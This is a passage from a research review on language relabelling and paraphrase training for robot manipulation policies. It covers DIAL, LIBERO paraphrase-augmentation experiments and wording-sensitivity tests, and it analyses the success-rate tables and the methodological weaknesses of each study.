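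CLIP chose 3,675 different sentences, and 86.3% of them came from the crowd workers. The GPT-3 share may be slightly understated, since a GPT-3 sentence that duplicated a worker's counted as the worker's. Even so, GPT-3 contributed little of the wording. DIAL mostly took a sentence that a person had written about one episode and attached it to other episodes that looked similar.

#### Choosing how many labels to keep

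For each of the 80,000 episodes, CLIP ranks all the candidate sentences by closeness. Under top-k selection, every episode gets the k best sentences. Under min-p selection, the ranking first becomes a set of probabilities, and an episode m keeps only the sentences ℓ that reach a threshold p:

$$P(\ell\mid m)=\frac{e^{\,t_\ell\cdot v_m/\alpha}}{\sum_{\ell'}e^{\,t_{\ell'}\cdot v_m/\alpha}}\ \ge\ p$$

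The sum runs over the whole pool, so the probabilities add up to 1 and at most 1/p sentences can pass. An episode may also get no new label.

In the conference version of the paper, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2023) show the ten best candidates for an episode with the command "place green can in white bowl". The first six are enough to show how the two rules differ.

| Rank | What the candidate sentence adds or changes | Probability | Accurate? |
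|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bowl is at the left side of the table | 0.2244 | Yes |
| 2 | The bowl becomes a "white cup" | 0.1408 | Yes |
| 3 | The can is close to the water bottle | 0.1209 | No |
| 4 | The bowl is plastic | 0.0699 | Yes |
| 5 | The can starts at the bottom right of the table | 0.0664 | Yes |
| 6 | The can is silver | 0.0429 | No |

With k = 1 or p = 0.2, the episode gets only the first sentence. With k = 3 or p = 0.1, it gets three sentences, one of them false. With p = 0.3 it gets no sentences, and with k = 10 it gets all ten, five of them false. Most of the accurate sentences in the table add a fact about the scene, such as a location or a material.

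In the last step, a policy based on RT-1's design learns by ordinary behaviour cloning from the human descriptions, the operators' commands and the new labels together. Its language input is the sentence vector from the fine-tuned CLIP.

### The robot trials

Xiao and colleagues tested each policy on 60 instructions that didn't appear in its training data. They sorted these into 34 spatial instructions ("raise the left most can"), 16 rephrased ones ("pick up the apple fruit") and 10 semantic ones, which ask for something the demonstrations never showed, such as moving a bag away from the other objects. They ran 80 trials of each policy in the main comparison.

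Three of the methods compared vary the language without using images. One adds random noise to the sentence vectors, one swaps words using the synonym list, and one replaces whole instructions with GPT-3's alternatives. The training data for every policy also included the human descriptions and the operators' commands. The table gives success rates in per cent, with the number of successes in brackets.

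| New labels | Spatial | Rephrased | Semantic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0 (23) | 60.0 (9) | 15.4 (2) | 42.5 (34) |
| Random noise | 36.0 (18) | 40.0 (6) | 23.1 (3) | 33.8 (27) |
| Synonyms | 28.0 (14) | 46.7 (7) | 7.7 (1) | 27.5 (22) |
| GPT-3 without images | 28.0 (14) | 46.7 (7) | 23.1 (3) | 30.0 (24) |
| DIAL | 68.0 (34) | 66.7 (10) | 30.8 (4) | 60.0 (48) |

The counts are reconstructed from the percentages, which fit 50 spatial, 15 rephrased and 13 semantic trials. The totals match if every policy failed the two remaining trials.

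DIAL raised overall success by 17.5 points, from 42.5% to 60%. The "over 41%" in the paper's introduction is the relative improvement. With 80 trials per policy, the standard error of the difference between two policies is about 8 points, so the gain is a little over two standard errors. These real-robot trials are decent evidence, though far from overwhelming.

The evidence that text-only augmentation does harm is weaker. The synonym policy scored about two standard errors below the policy with no new labels, the GPT-3 policy somewhat less, and the noise policy about one. This isn't enough to conclude that synonyms damage a policy. But all three scored lower, and on the rephrased instructions, where rewriting should help most, none did better than the policy with no new labels.

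#### More labels or better labels

Xiao and colleagues trained six versions of DIAL with different selection rules, and had people judge how many of the labels were accurate.

| Selection rule | New labels | Accurate labels (%) | Spatial | Rephrased | Semantic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 1 | 80,000 | 68.0 | 62.0 | 40.0 | 23.1 | 50.0 |
| Best 3 | 240,000 | 65.3 | 62.0 | 40.0 | 15.4 | 48.8 |
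| Best 10 | 800,000 | 57.0 | 37.5 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| p = 0.1 | 128,422 | 61.9 | 44.0 | 46.7 | 23.1 | 40.0 |
| p = 0.2 | 38,516 | 68.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 30.8 | 60.0 |
| p = 0.3 | 17,013 | 76.0 | 62.0 | 53.3 | 46.2 | 56.3 |

Accuracy dropped quickly for lower-ranked sentences, and the twentieth sentence for an episode was right only 20% of the time. The two least accurate sets of labels produced the two worst policies, both of which did worse than the policy trained with no new labels. The best policy trained on fewer than one new label for every two episodes, so most episodes got none.

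However, accuracy can't fully explain the results. The "best 1" and p = 0.2 sets are almost equally accurate, but the policy trained on the smaller set scored 10 points higher. That gap could be due to chance or to the mix of training data, since a larger set of machine labels may leave the 5,600 human descriptions a smaller share of the total.

DIAL's headline figure of 60.0% is the best score among its six versions on these same 60 instructions, whereas each text-only method appears in only one version. The six versions average about 48%, so DIAL's true advantage over no augmentation is probably smaller than 17.5 points.

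### Where the gain came from

DIAL succeeded in 14 more trials than the policy without new labels. Eleven of the additional successes were on spatial instructions, two on semantic instructions and one on rephrased instructions. That one success raised the rate on rephrased instructions from 60.0% (nine successes) to 66.7% (ten).

The gain on spatial instructions held across more versions of DIAL than the gain on rephrased ones. Four of the six versions beat the plain policy's 46.0% on spatial instructions, by at least 16 points. On rephrased instructions, only the headline version beat the plain policy's 60.0%, and the other five did worse.

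#### Labels that depend on what the robot did

The difference has a simple explanation in terms of information. Let o be what the robot sees, ℓ the old command, ℓ′ the new label and a the operator's action. A text-only model produces ℓ′ from ℓ alone, perhaps with some randomness. It follows that

$$P(a\mid o,\ell,\ell')=P(a\mid o,\ell)$$

Reading the rewritten command doesn't help someone predict the operator's movement if they already have the picture and the original command.

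Suppose two cans of cola stand on the counter, and the operator took the left can in some demonstrations of "pick coke can" and the right can in others. The policy can't tell from the command which can to take, and rewording it as "lift the coca cola" doesn't help. DIAL's labeler uses the last image of each episode, which shows which can is gone, so it can label some episodes "pick the left can" and others "pick the right can". The words then help to predict the movement, without any new demonstrations.

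A model that sees only the opening image can mention the laptop beside the mug, but if there are two similar mugs, it has to guess which one the robot will take.

Text-only rewriting can still be useful, for example by bringing the word "hob" into the training data for the first time. But it can't help the policy distinguish two demonstrations that had the same original label, and most of the spatial test instructions depend on that kind of distinction.

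The policies' behavior in the trials fits this account. From one starting scene, the DIAL policy took the left, middle or right can as instructed, while policies trained without DIAL's labels repeated the same movement or chose a can at random. A robot that chooses at random between two cans and always grasps successfully will be right half the time, so the plain policy could have scored its 46.0% on spatial instructions without understanding "left" and "right". The comparison is rough because some scenes had more than two objects.

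#### The human descriptions still mattered

Xiao and colleagues also trained policies on parts of the data, and the results complicate the story.

- Operators' commands alone gave 33.8% success, and adding DIAL's labels to them gave 36.7%.
- Human descriptions alone gave 27.5%, and adding DIAL's labels to them gave 47.5%.
- Commands and human descriptions together gave 42.5%, and adding DIAL's labels to both gave 60.0%.

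DIAL's labels helped a lot when the training data also included the 5,600 human descriptions, but barely helped without them. Nearly a third of the labels were false, so perhaps the policy needed some reliable descriptions to make use of the rest. Or the 36.7% result without the human descriptions may have been low by chance. Either way, the experiment doesn't support fully replacing human annotation with relabelling.

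#### Was the comparison fair?

All five policies in the main comparison, including the one with no new labels, used the further-trained CLIP for language input, so the encoder alone does not explain DIAL's lead. The choice of encoder does make some difference. When Xiao and colleagues replaced CLIP with the Universal Sentence Encoder, an older model for turning sentences into vectors, the "best 1" version of DIAL fell from 50.0% to 43.3%. The further-trained CLIP may also be part of the reason that the plain policy did fairly well on rephrased instructions, since it had already trained on the crowd workers' free wording.

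Xiao and colleagues collected the test instructions from a different group of people and from GPT-3, which had also written half the pool of candidate labels. They removed any test instruction that matched a training sentence exactly, ignoring capitals and punctuation. This ensures only a weak form of novelty, since "pick up the left apple" could stay in the test even if "pick the left apple" was a training label. GPT-3 probably contributed little to the overlap between training and test, because CLIP selected so few of its sentences. The bigger issue is that the workers' sentences and the test both contain many phrases about left and right, and DIAL spread the workers' sentences over thousands more episodes.

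The DIAL policy seems to have learned something about what "left" means, because the cans' positions vary between scenes and a memorized movement wouldn't reach them. But the trials mostly test the word in short commands much like those in the policy's training data.

The test's composition also favors grounded labels. About five in eight trials were spatial, so a method that adds spatial information will lead the overall ranking. A test made mostly of synonyms would have produced a much narrower gap, if any. The rephrased group isn't purely about wording either. "Lift the yellow rectangle" and "grab the white can" replace a name with a color or a shape, so the policy must use vision as well as vocabulary. Another instruction in the group, "take the can from the left side of the counter", looks spatial.

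The text-only baselines were weak. The synonym list offered "chalice" for "bowl", so it tested synonyms poorly. The GPT-3 baseline is even less useful because the paper gives conflicting accounts of its prompt. One appendix describes a separate prompt meant to keep each instruction's meaning. Another names the prompt that Xiao and colleagues had tuned to invent details, which would have produced labels about nonexistent sinks and vases, with no CLIP filter to remove them. If they used that prompt, the 30.0% measures the effect of false labels as much as the effect of rewording. A current language model with a careful prompt would write far better paraphrases than either baseline. DIAL's trials therefore show that information about the scene helped, but they don't show whether good paraphrases would have helped.

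Some failures show that the DIAL policy's understanding of language was still limited. Asked to "move orange near to the chip bag", it reversed the order of the two objects, although the command was similar in pattern to 342 of the training commands. Asked to move a can to the bottom of the table, it moved the can to the right.

### Labels that describe the movement

Two still images can't show how the robot moved between them, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that DIAL's labels miss timing and manner. They suggest labeling whole videos next. Hu and colleagues do roughly this with their detailed descriptions, and their results follow the same pattern as DIAL's.

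They trained policies on different mixtures of short goals and detailed descriptions and tested them in a simulator for two-armed robots. With their largest dataset, short goals alone gave 71.8% success on the easier test, detailed descriptions alone gave 78.3%, and an equal mixture gave 86.8%. They think the short goals specify what to achieve and the detailed descriptions specify how to do it. They also suspect that a policy trained only on hundred-word descriptions sees too few commands like the ones people give.

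Their trials on a real robot test meaning more directly. They kept the scene nearly the same and changed one detail of the instruction, such as whether to take the red or the blue pan. They ran ten trials of each version, scored out of 100 with credit for partial success. The equal mixture scored higher than short goals on every detail they tested.

| Detail that the instruction specifies | Short goals only | Equal mixture | Gain |
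|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the object stands or lies | 24 | 47 | 23 |
| Color of the object | 22 | 40 | 18 |
| Direction of approach | 60 | 78 | 18 |
| Direction of rotation | 76 | 86 | 10 |
| Which arm to use | 60 | 64 | 4 |

The gains were largest for details that short goals leave out altogether, and smaller for rotation and choice of arm, which the task sometimes implies. We would expect this if new labels help by supplying missing facts.

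Hu and colleagues say they changed only the language, but they may also have changed how often the policy saw each recording. In the largest dataset, the detailed descriptions cover 5,872 selected recordings, while the short goals cover 84,067. Drawing half the training examples from the detailed set therefore shows the policy those selected recordings far more often. According to one passage, the two sets were built from the pretraining data, but according to another, the mixture applies only in later fine-tuning, so it is hard to be sure exactly what differed between the policies.

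The gains also shrank when an instruction combined familiar parts in a new way. The training tasks taught the robot to place an object in the left bowl with either hand. When Hu and colleagues asked for the left hand and the right bowl, the policy trained on short goals scored 0 out of 100 and the equal mixture scored 10. Detailed labels made the robot better at choosing the arm, but it still failed to combine that choice with the right bowl.

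## Does training on paraphrases carry over to wordings the policy has not seen?

DIAL's trials left open whether good paraphrases would help a robot policy by themselves. Li and colleagues tested this in simulation with much better controls. One policy's success rate fell 38 points when a single paraphrase replaced its training instruction. After brief extra training on rewordings, the drop disappeared, and the policy did equally well on conversational phrasings that were not in its training data. However, every new phrasing kept the objects' names, and renamed objects cause most of the failures on LIBERO-Para.

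### A short round of extra training

The main policy was the version of OpenVLA already trained on LIBERO-Spatial. In that suite, the robot always picks up a black bowl and puts it on a plate. The scene contains two such bowls, and the instruction identifies the right one by its position, such as next to the cookie box or on the stove.

Li and colleagues prompted Claude Opus 5, a language model, to write five kinds of paraphrase for each task while preserving every object, color, location and goal. Claude Sonnet 5 then rejected candidates it judged to change the task, and a similarity filter removed a few more. From the rest, the researchers kept the seven most varied sentences of each kind for each task. They trained on the free rewordings, synonym swaps and restructured sentences, a total of 210 sentences across the ten tasks, and reserved the conversational phrasings and sentences with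 typing errors for testing.

The extra training used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The demonstrations and actions stayed the same, but each training example used a random paraphrase of its task's instruction. Training ran for 2,000 steps with eight examples per step, so each sentence appeared about 76 times.

Li and colleagues also trained a control policy on the same demonstrations for the same number of steps, but with only the canonical instructions. They ran every policy from the same 250 starting positions. The table gives success rates in per cent.

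| Policy | Canonical instruction | Free rewordings (in the augmented training) | Conversational phrasings (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 85.6 | 47.6 | 57.6 |
| Control, first run | 82.8 | 50.8 | 56.4 |
| Control, second run | 80.0 | 43.2 | 52.4 |
| Augmented, first run | 81.6 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| Augmented, second run | 83.2 | 81.2 | 84.0 |

More training alone barely helped the policy handle paraphrases. The control still lost 32.0 points under the free rewordings in the first run and 36.8 in the second. The augmented policy gained 2.0 points in one run and lost 2.0 in the other, both well within the margin of error. On the conversational phrasings, the augmented policy beat the control by 27.2 points in the first run (95% interval 20.8 to 34.0).

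Each paraphrase score is based on only 30 sentences, three per task, with about eight attempts at each. When Li and colleagues widened their intervals to account for the small number of tasks and phrasings, the interval for the augmented policy's change on held-out phrasings ran from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 8.8. Even a 5.2-point loss would be much smaller than the control's.

Before this training changed it, the policy had learned the demonstrations almost perfectly, but only when given the canonical instruction. At the first training step, its loss was 0.0002 with that instruction and 2.68 with a paraphrase, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 99.98% and 7%, respectively, for each part of the demonstrator's action.

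Fixing this took only 16,000 examples, less than a third of the roughly 53,000 recorded moments in the demonstrations. Perhaps the language model inside OpenVLA already represented the 210 sentences as similar, and the extra training mainly connected that similarity to the robot's movements. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but it would fit the optimistic view of augmentation.

#### Kinds of rewording

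The gains covered every kind of paraphrase, including the two that training left out.

| Kind of paraphrase | In the augmented training? | Change for the untouched policy (points) | Change for the augmented policy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free rewordings | Yes | −38.0 | +2.0 |
| Synonyms, same sentence structure | Yes | −14.8 | +0.8 |
| Rebuilt sentences | Yes | −48.0 | −2.4 |
| Conversational phrasings | No | −28.0 | +2.0 |
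| Typing errors and odd capitals | No | −28.8 | −6.8 |

The original policy's performance dropped most on instructions with a changed sentence structure, such as one that first states where the bowl is and then adds that "its new spot is on the plate". Performance dropped much less when words were replaced within the original structure, though the objects' names stayed the same.

Typing errors are the better test of transfer because the training sentences contained nothing like them. The augmented policy lost 6.8 points on instructions with typing errors (interval 0.4 to 13.2), about a quarter of the loss before augmentation. The loss is not significant once Li and colleagues correct for testing five kinds of change.

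#### What happened to the canonical instruction

In the first run, success on the canonical instruction fell from 85.6% to 81.6% for the augmented policy and to 82.8% for the control. In the second run, the augmented policy fell to 83.2% and the control to 80.0%. The drop therefore seems to come from the additional training itself and not from the paraphrases. Training for 5,000 steps at five times the learning rate cut success to 75.6% with paraphrases and 76.8% without.

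Paraphrases replaced all the canonical instructions in the augmented policy's extra training, so what it remembered of those instructions came from earlier training. A half-and-half mix of the two scored 82.4% on the canonical instructions, no improvement beyond the noise, and lost 4.0 points on paraphrases.

#### Forcing the answers to agree

Augmentation pushes two sentences toward the same action only indirectly, because each has to match the demonstrator. Li and colleagues also tried making the policy's answers agree directly. For each training example, they ran the policy with both the canonical instruction ℓ and a paraphrase ℓ′, and minimized

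$$\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o,\ell'),a\big)+\tfrac12\,\mathcal{L}\big(\pi(o,\ell),a\big)+\lambda\,D\big(p_{\ell},\,p_{\ell'}\big)$$

Here p<sub>ℓ</sub> and p<sub>ℓ′</sub> are the probabilities the policy gives to possible actions under each sentence, D measures how far apart they are, and λ sets the weight of the agreement term.

The added term made no measurable difference. With λ = 1, success fell by 2.8 points under paraphrases, against 4.0 for the same mixture without the term. Success on held-out phrasings was 2.4 points lower than with plain augmentation. Both differences are within the noise. This makes sense, because if the policy predicts the demonstrator's action from two wordings of an instruction, its predictions already agree.

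### A harder suite and a stronger policy

In LIBERO-Spatial, a policy can sometimes find the right bowl without the instruction. LIBERO-Goal has a single scene, so the policy can't tell from the scene which task to do. When Li and colleagues repeated the training on LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA's drop on paraphrased instructions shrank from 36.8 points to 4.0, while the control dropped 43.6 points. They used only the free rewordings in this test, so it doesn't measure transfer to held-out phrasings.

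Transfer was measured on LIBERO-Goal for OpenVLA-OFT, a stronger policy that uses the same underlying model but also receives readings of the robot's own position and images from a wrist camera. Its losses were smaller to begin with.

| OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal | Canonical instruction | Free rewordings | Conversational phrasings (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 100.0 | 89.6 | 92.0 |
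| Control | 97.2 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| Augmented | 96.8 | 96.8 | 94.8 |

The evidence for transfer on the stronger policy is positive but weak. Success on held-out phrasings rose only from 92.0% to 94.8%, or seven more successes in 250 attempts. Against the control, the gain was 4.8 points, with an interval of 0.8 to 8.8. The gap between success on canonical and held-out phrasings shrank from 8.0 points to 2.0, but 3.2 points of that came from a fall in the canonical score.

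### How much each policy relies on its instruction

A policy could become immune to paraphrases by ignoring the instruction. The wrong-instruction probe tests for this. When Li and colleagues gave the augmented OpenVLA the instruction for a different LIBERO-Spatial task, it completed the original task in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 2.4% before the extra training. Its language share, the part of its success that depends on having the correct instruction, stayed at 97%. On LIBERO-Goal, neither augmented policy completed the original task when given a wrong instruction. So the augmented policies still used the words, but the probe can't show whether they understood them.

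Li and colleagues also ran the probe on three released policies in all four LIBERO suites, before any paraphrase training. The suites differ greatly in how much they require language.

| Policy | Suite | Success, correct instruction (%) | Success, wrong instruction (%) | Language share (%) | Change under one paraphrase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 85.6 | 2.4 | 97 | −38.0 |
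| OpenVLA | Object | 87.6 | 1.2 | 99 | −15.6 |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 76.0 | 0.0 | 100 | −36.8 |
| OpenVLA | Long | 55.0 | 0.0 | 100 | −19.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 96.8 | 74.4 | 23 | −1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 98.0 | 96.4 | 2 | −1.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100 | −10.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 95.0 | 87.0 | 8 | −3.0 |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 98.8 | 72.4 | 27 | −1.2 |
| π0.5 | Object | 98.0 | 32.0 | 67 | +1.0 |
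| π0.5 | Goal | 97.2 | 0.0 | 100 | −7.2 |
| π0.5 | Long | 95.0 | 58.0 | 39 | −4.0 |

In LIBERO-Long, each task has its own scene, so the wrong instruction always asks for something the scene doesn't contain. LIBERO-Long's language shares therefore measure what a policy does when it can't follow the instruction.

A low paraphrase loss means little when a policy barely uses the instruction. On LIBERO-Object, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 98.0% of the time with the correct instruction and 96.4% with the wrong one, so a paraphrase that does no more harm than another task's instruction can lower success by at most 1.6 points. The two stronger policies have a clear paraphrase loss only on LIBERO-Goal, where success depends entirely on the instruction. They lose 7 to 10% of the success that the instruction provides there, compared with 48% for OpenVLA. They follow most of these rewordings without special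 training.

On LIBERO-Object, two thirds of π0.5's success depends on the instruction, yet paraphrasing the instruction does not reduce that success. All ten tasks in the suite ask the robot to put a grocery item in a basket, and they differ only in the item's name. The paraphrases always keep the name, so the policy can succeed by recognizing "ketchup" or "butter" without understanding the rest of the instruction.

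### Why combining paraphrases at run time did not work

Retraining would be unnecessary if a program could reword the user's request several times, run the policy on each version and combine the results. Language models often give better answers this way. Li and colleagues explain why the approach needn't work for robot policies. They write the action that the policy chooses under phrasing k as

$$A_k=a^{*}+b_k+\varepsilon_k$$

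where a\* is a correct action, b<sub>k</sub> is the error that this phrasing causes every time, and ε<sub>k</sub> is random noise that averages to zero. If the policy averages K such actions with independent noise, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\bar A-a^{*}\rVert^2=\Big\lVert\frac1K\sum_{k}b_k\Big\rVert^2+\frac1{K^2}\sum_{k}\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\varepsilon_k\rVert^2$$

The noise term shrinks as K grows, but the first term, the bias, shrinks only if the errors from different phrasings cancel. If every paraphrase moves the robot's hand two centimeters too far left, the average is also two centimeters too far left.

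In practice, the robot executed the action closest to all the others, since averaging two good grasps from opposite sides could cause a collision. With OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, success was 47.6% with one paraphrase and 53.2% when the robot executed the action closest to the others from three paraphrases, a difference within the noise. Choosing the paraphrase about which the policy was most confident gave 57.6%. All of these are far below the 85.6% for the canonical instruction.

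Drawing four random actions under a single paraphrase and taking the most central one raised success to 58.0%. Reducing noise therefore helps, but success was still 27.6 points lower than with the canonical instruction. Most of the loss is bias that the paraphrases share. Once the policy had trained on paraphrases, combining them did no harm but gave no measurable gain.

### How new were the unseen wordings?

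The conversational phrasings were new strings, but they were close to the training sentences in several ways that make the transfer result less impressive.

#### The objects kept their names

On LIBERO-Goal, the same OpenVLA-OFT policy lost 10.4 points under Li and colleagues' paraphrases and about 33 under Kim and colleagues' LIBERO-Para paraphrases. Most of the gap comes from different names for the objects. When the object keeps its name, the policy loses only about 8 points on LIBERO-Para, roughly the loss Li and colleagues found.

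Li and colleagues' training therefore fixed the smaller of the two problems. A policy that has seen 21 new sentences about "the stove" has still never seen "hob" or "cooktop" paired with an action. Such training might help it handle those words if varied sentences make it rely more on the language model's knowledge of word meanings, but we can't tell from these experiments whether that happens.

#### The same model wrote both sets

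Claude Opus 5 wrote both the training paraphrases and the held-out ones. In the examples Li and colleagues print, a training sentence and a held-out sentence for the same task both begin "the plate is where". The held-out sentence is chattier and ends with "could you do that", but a policy trained on the first sentence would already have seen much of the wording in the second.

The held-out set was the hardest by one measure, because its sentences were the farthest from the canonical instructions according to a model that turns sentences into vectors. But the untouched OpenVLA scored 10 points higher on them than on the free rewordings. The distance to the nearest training sentence matters most for transfer, and Li and colleagues did not measure it.

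#### A simple string matcher does well too

Li and colleagues also tried a method that has no understanding of language. It breaks each sentence into overlapping three-letter pieces and finds the canonical instruction that shares the most pieces with the paraphrase. The method resembles Policy A in the earlier illustration, with only ten stored strings. It picked the right task for 88.6% of the conversational phrasings on LIBERO-Spatial and 98.6% on LIBERO-Goal.

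The matcher was tested only on whether it found the right sentence, and the robot was not run with the sentences it chose. Multiplying the matcher's accuracy by the original policy's success rate on canonical instructions gives a rough estimate of their combined success rate. For OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, the estimate is about 76%, somewhat below the augmented policy's 83.6%. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Goal, it is about 99%, above the augmented policy's 94.8%.

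Simple letter matching can nearly pass the held-out test, so a policy could do well on it without tracking meaning. The augmented policy may well do something better than matching, as its lead on LIBERO-Spatial hints, but it also had 21 more sentences per task to match against. The matcher was much less accurate on LIBERO-Spatial's rebuilt sentences (75.7%), so those would have made a harder held-out set.

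#### Some paraphrases changed the task

The researcher kept a test paraphrase only if a robot doing exactly what the original instruction said would also be doing exactly what the paraphrase said. This standard ruled out 78 of the 240 paraphrases.

The rejected sentences are a rough test of sensitivity. If a rejected sentence does describe a different task, a policy that follows meaning should complete the original task less often. The untouched policies behaved this way on LIBERO-Goal. OpenVLA lost 55.8 points on the rejected sentences and 31.8 on the accepted ones, while OpenVLA-OFT lost 17.3 and 8.6 points, respectively.

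After paraphrase training on LIBERO-Spatial, the augmented policy's success fell by 1.9 points on the rejected sentences and rose by 4.9 on the accepted ones, while the control's fell by 40.2 and 25.9 points, respectively. Li and colleagues say they can't tell whether the augmented policy had become insensitive to real changes or the researcher's labels were too strict for that suite.

The training data may be part of the reason. The free rewordings in this comparison were also used in training, each paired with the original task's action. If some of them changed the task, the policy was trained to ignore the change. Across the three kinds of paraphrase used in training, about a third of the test attempts on LIBERO-Spatial used a sentence the researcher had rejected. By that strict standard, a similar share of the 210 training labels may have been wrong.

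### Two studies with weaker tests

#### Splitting episodes and rewording their labels

Kuramshin and colleagues used Gemini to split LIBERO demonstrations into sub-tasks and reword the labels. They trained two policies on the results, π0-FAST (a VLA) and Octo (a smaller policy without a pretrained vision-language model). They reworded the instructions for 14 existing tasks themselves and ran 30 attempts at each. Some rewordings changed the order of the clauses, and others dropped details, so that "close the bottom drawer of the cabinet" became "close the drawer".

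The experiment compared policies trained on the original data, on the original data plus split episodes, and on the original data plus split episodes with reworded labels. All three were trained for the same number of steps, so extra training doesn't explain any differences between them. The table gives their success rates on the reworded instructions in per cent, with standard errors.

| Policy | Type of task | Original data | With split episodes | With split episodes and reworded labels |
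|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | One goal | 47 ± 20 | 77 ± 7 | 67 ± 14 |
| π0-FAST | Two goals, both completed | 36 ± 8 | 35 ± 7 | 39 ± 10 |
| Octo | One goal | 82 ± 2 | 76 ± 17 | 91 ± 6 |
| Octo | Two goals, both completed | 30 ± 7 | 28 ± 5 | 31 ± 5 |

On tasks with one goal, the full method raised success by 20 points for π0-FAST and 9 for Octo. (The paper's text swaps these two figures.) The gain for π0-FAST is smaller than the standard error of the difference, which is about 24 points if the two errors are independent. The gain for Octo is about one and a half standard errors. Success on tasks with two goals barely changed.

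Rewording didn't clearly contribute to the gains. π0-FAST reached 77% with splitting alone and 67% with splitting and rewording together. For Octo, rewording seemed to help. No policy was trained on reworded labels without splitting the episodes, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of rewording alone.

Kuramshin and colleagues also chose settings in ways that favored good scores. They used test performance to decide when to stop training, and they reported the best ratio of original to new data for each mixture. Octo's score on reworded tasks with one goal ranged from 69% to 89% depending on that ratio, a spread larger than the 9-point gain. The evidence for transfer to new wordings is therefore weak, although the design has an advantage over Li and colleagues' because the test sentences came from people and the training labels from a model.

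#### Five sentences for a hundred recordings

*Enhancing Linguistic Generalization of VLA* (Shin, 2026) trained OpenVLA on 100 recordings from BridgeData V2, a collection of real-robot data. A scripted program produced these recordings, so they had no human instructions. A language model generated sentences from the first, middle and last images of recordings. Shin selected five, including "In order to pick up the object, the robot should", and paired them with the recordings at random.

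The test compared the policy's predicted actions with the recorded ones. OpenVLA divides the range of each part of an action into 256 steps. After the training, the share of predictions that matched exactly fell from 6.62% to 5.09%, and the share within five steps rose from 40.76% to 42.47%. Shin concludes that varied instructions made the policy more robust.

That conclusion doesn't follow from these numbers. Shin did not run the policy on a robot or in a simulator, compare familiar wordings with new ones, or train a control on a single instruction. A gain of 1.7 points could come from training on any 100 recordings of this kind. The sentences are also poorly suited to teaching language. Most name no particular object, and the random pairing means a sentence gives almost no information about which movement comes next, so training on them does little to make a policy use the words.

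### What each study held out

A test phrasing can be new in its exact wording, its sentence type, its words for the objects, or its author. The table compares the studies of relabelling on these four points, with DIAL included for reference.

| Test | New string? | New type of sentence? | New word for the object? | Different author from the training wording? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, conversational phrasings | Yes | Partly (polite and chatty forms) | No | No, Claude Opus 5 wrote both |
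| Li and colleagues, typing errors | Yes | Yes | No, though some names contain typos | No, Claude Opus 5 wrote both |
| Kuramshin and colleagues | Probably, but they report no check for overlap | Partly (reordered or shortened) | No in the examples given | Yes, the researchers wrote the test and Gemini the labels |
| Shin | No test of new wordings | No test | No test | No test |
| Xiao and colleagues (DIAL) | Yes, after removing exact matches | Little (mostly short commands) | Sometimes, as in "yellow rectangle" | Partly (new people, but also GPT-3) |

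No study has trained a policy on paraphrases and then systematically tested it on new names for objects, the change that hurts performance most on LIBERO-Para. Li and colleagues told their generator to keep every object's name, so for renamed objects their training set largely avoids the overlap that led Kim and colleagues to leave augmentation out of their study. Li and colleagues have also released their trained policies, so someone could test the augmented OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Para's renamed objects without further training.

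## How much does wording still matter after a policy has been trained on paraphrases?

Li and colleagues tested their policies only on the tasks and object names used in training. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) also studied a policy trained on rewordings, but some test tasks involved objects that the training instructions never name, and many of the requests came from people. Wording still mattered a lot. The policy succeeded in 36.1% of attempts with the canonical instructions and 23.0% with people's own requests, and adding one word changed its success rate on one task by 61 percentage points.

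### Where the policy came from

In *From Intention to Execution*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built INT-ACT, a collection of 50 simulated tasks for testing how well VLAs generalize. As part of that work, they took the released π0, the predecessor of π0.5, and trained it further on BridgeData V2. They trained a second version with paraphrased task instructions to find out whether a more diverse vocabulary would make the policy less sensitive to language. The paraphrases generally helped in their own tests, but changes in wording still lowered success.

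Their published settings for π0 are 1,024 examples per training step and 15 passes through the data, and training took about 17 hours on four graphics processors. Kwok, Zhang and colleagues also tested the paraphrase-trained version in *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026). They report that its paraphrases come from Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of robot datasets, and by their count it had 16 times as much training data as the plain version. Both versions are available through the project's code repository, ai4ce's *INT-ACT* (2025).

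Watts and Cui found that paraphrase training improved success on naturally phrased requests by 20% in relative terms, or about four percentage points at success rates near 25%. The plain policy, trained without paraphrases, is a reasonable control but not quite a matched one. Fang and colleagues chose which saved copy of it to keep by its scores on four simulated tasks. If they chose the paraphrase-trained copy the same way, the two may have trained for different lengths of time.

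### Single words that decide the outcome

Watts and Cui ran the policy in SIMPLER, a simulator that reproduces the setups of real-robot tests. They used 20 tasks in which the arm puts one object on or in another. Four came with the simulator, and they built the other 16 from its parts.

They then looked for pairs of phrasings that ask for the same thing, differ by one edit and produce clearly different success rates. A language model proposed candidates from a large set of phrasings they had already scored. They ran each phrasing 72 times, three from each of 24 starting layouts, and kept the pairs whose difference passed a significance test. These are some of the largest differences.

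| Change in wording | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|
| Adding "purple" to "eggplant", when it goes on a sponge | +61 |
| Adding "purple" to "eggplant" in another task | −30 |
| "Pepsi" becomes "pepsi" | +44 |
| Adding "black" to "keyboard" | +42 |
| "soda" becomes "pepsi" | +39 |
| Adding "yellow" to "plate" | −22 |
| "plate" becomes "dish" | −19 |

In the sponge task, the policy succeeded 69% of the time when the instruction called the eggplant purple and 8% when it left out the color. Including "purple" lowers success in another task, so no single rule for including or omitting the word works best for both.

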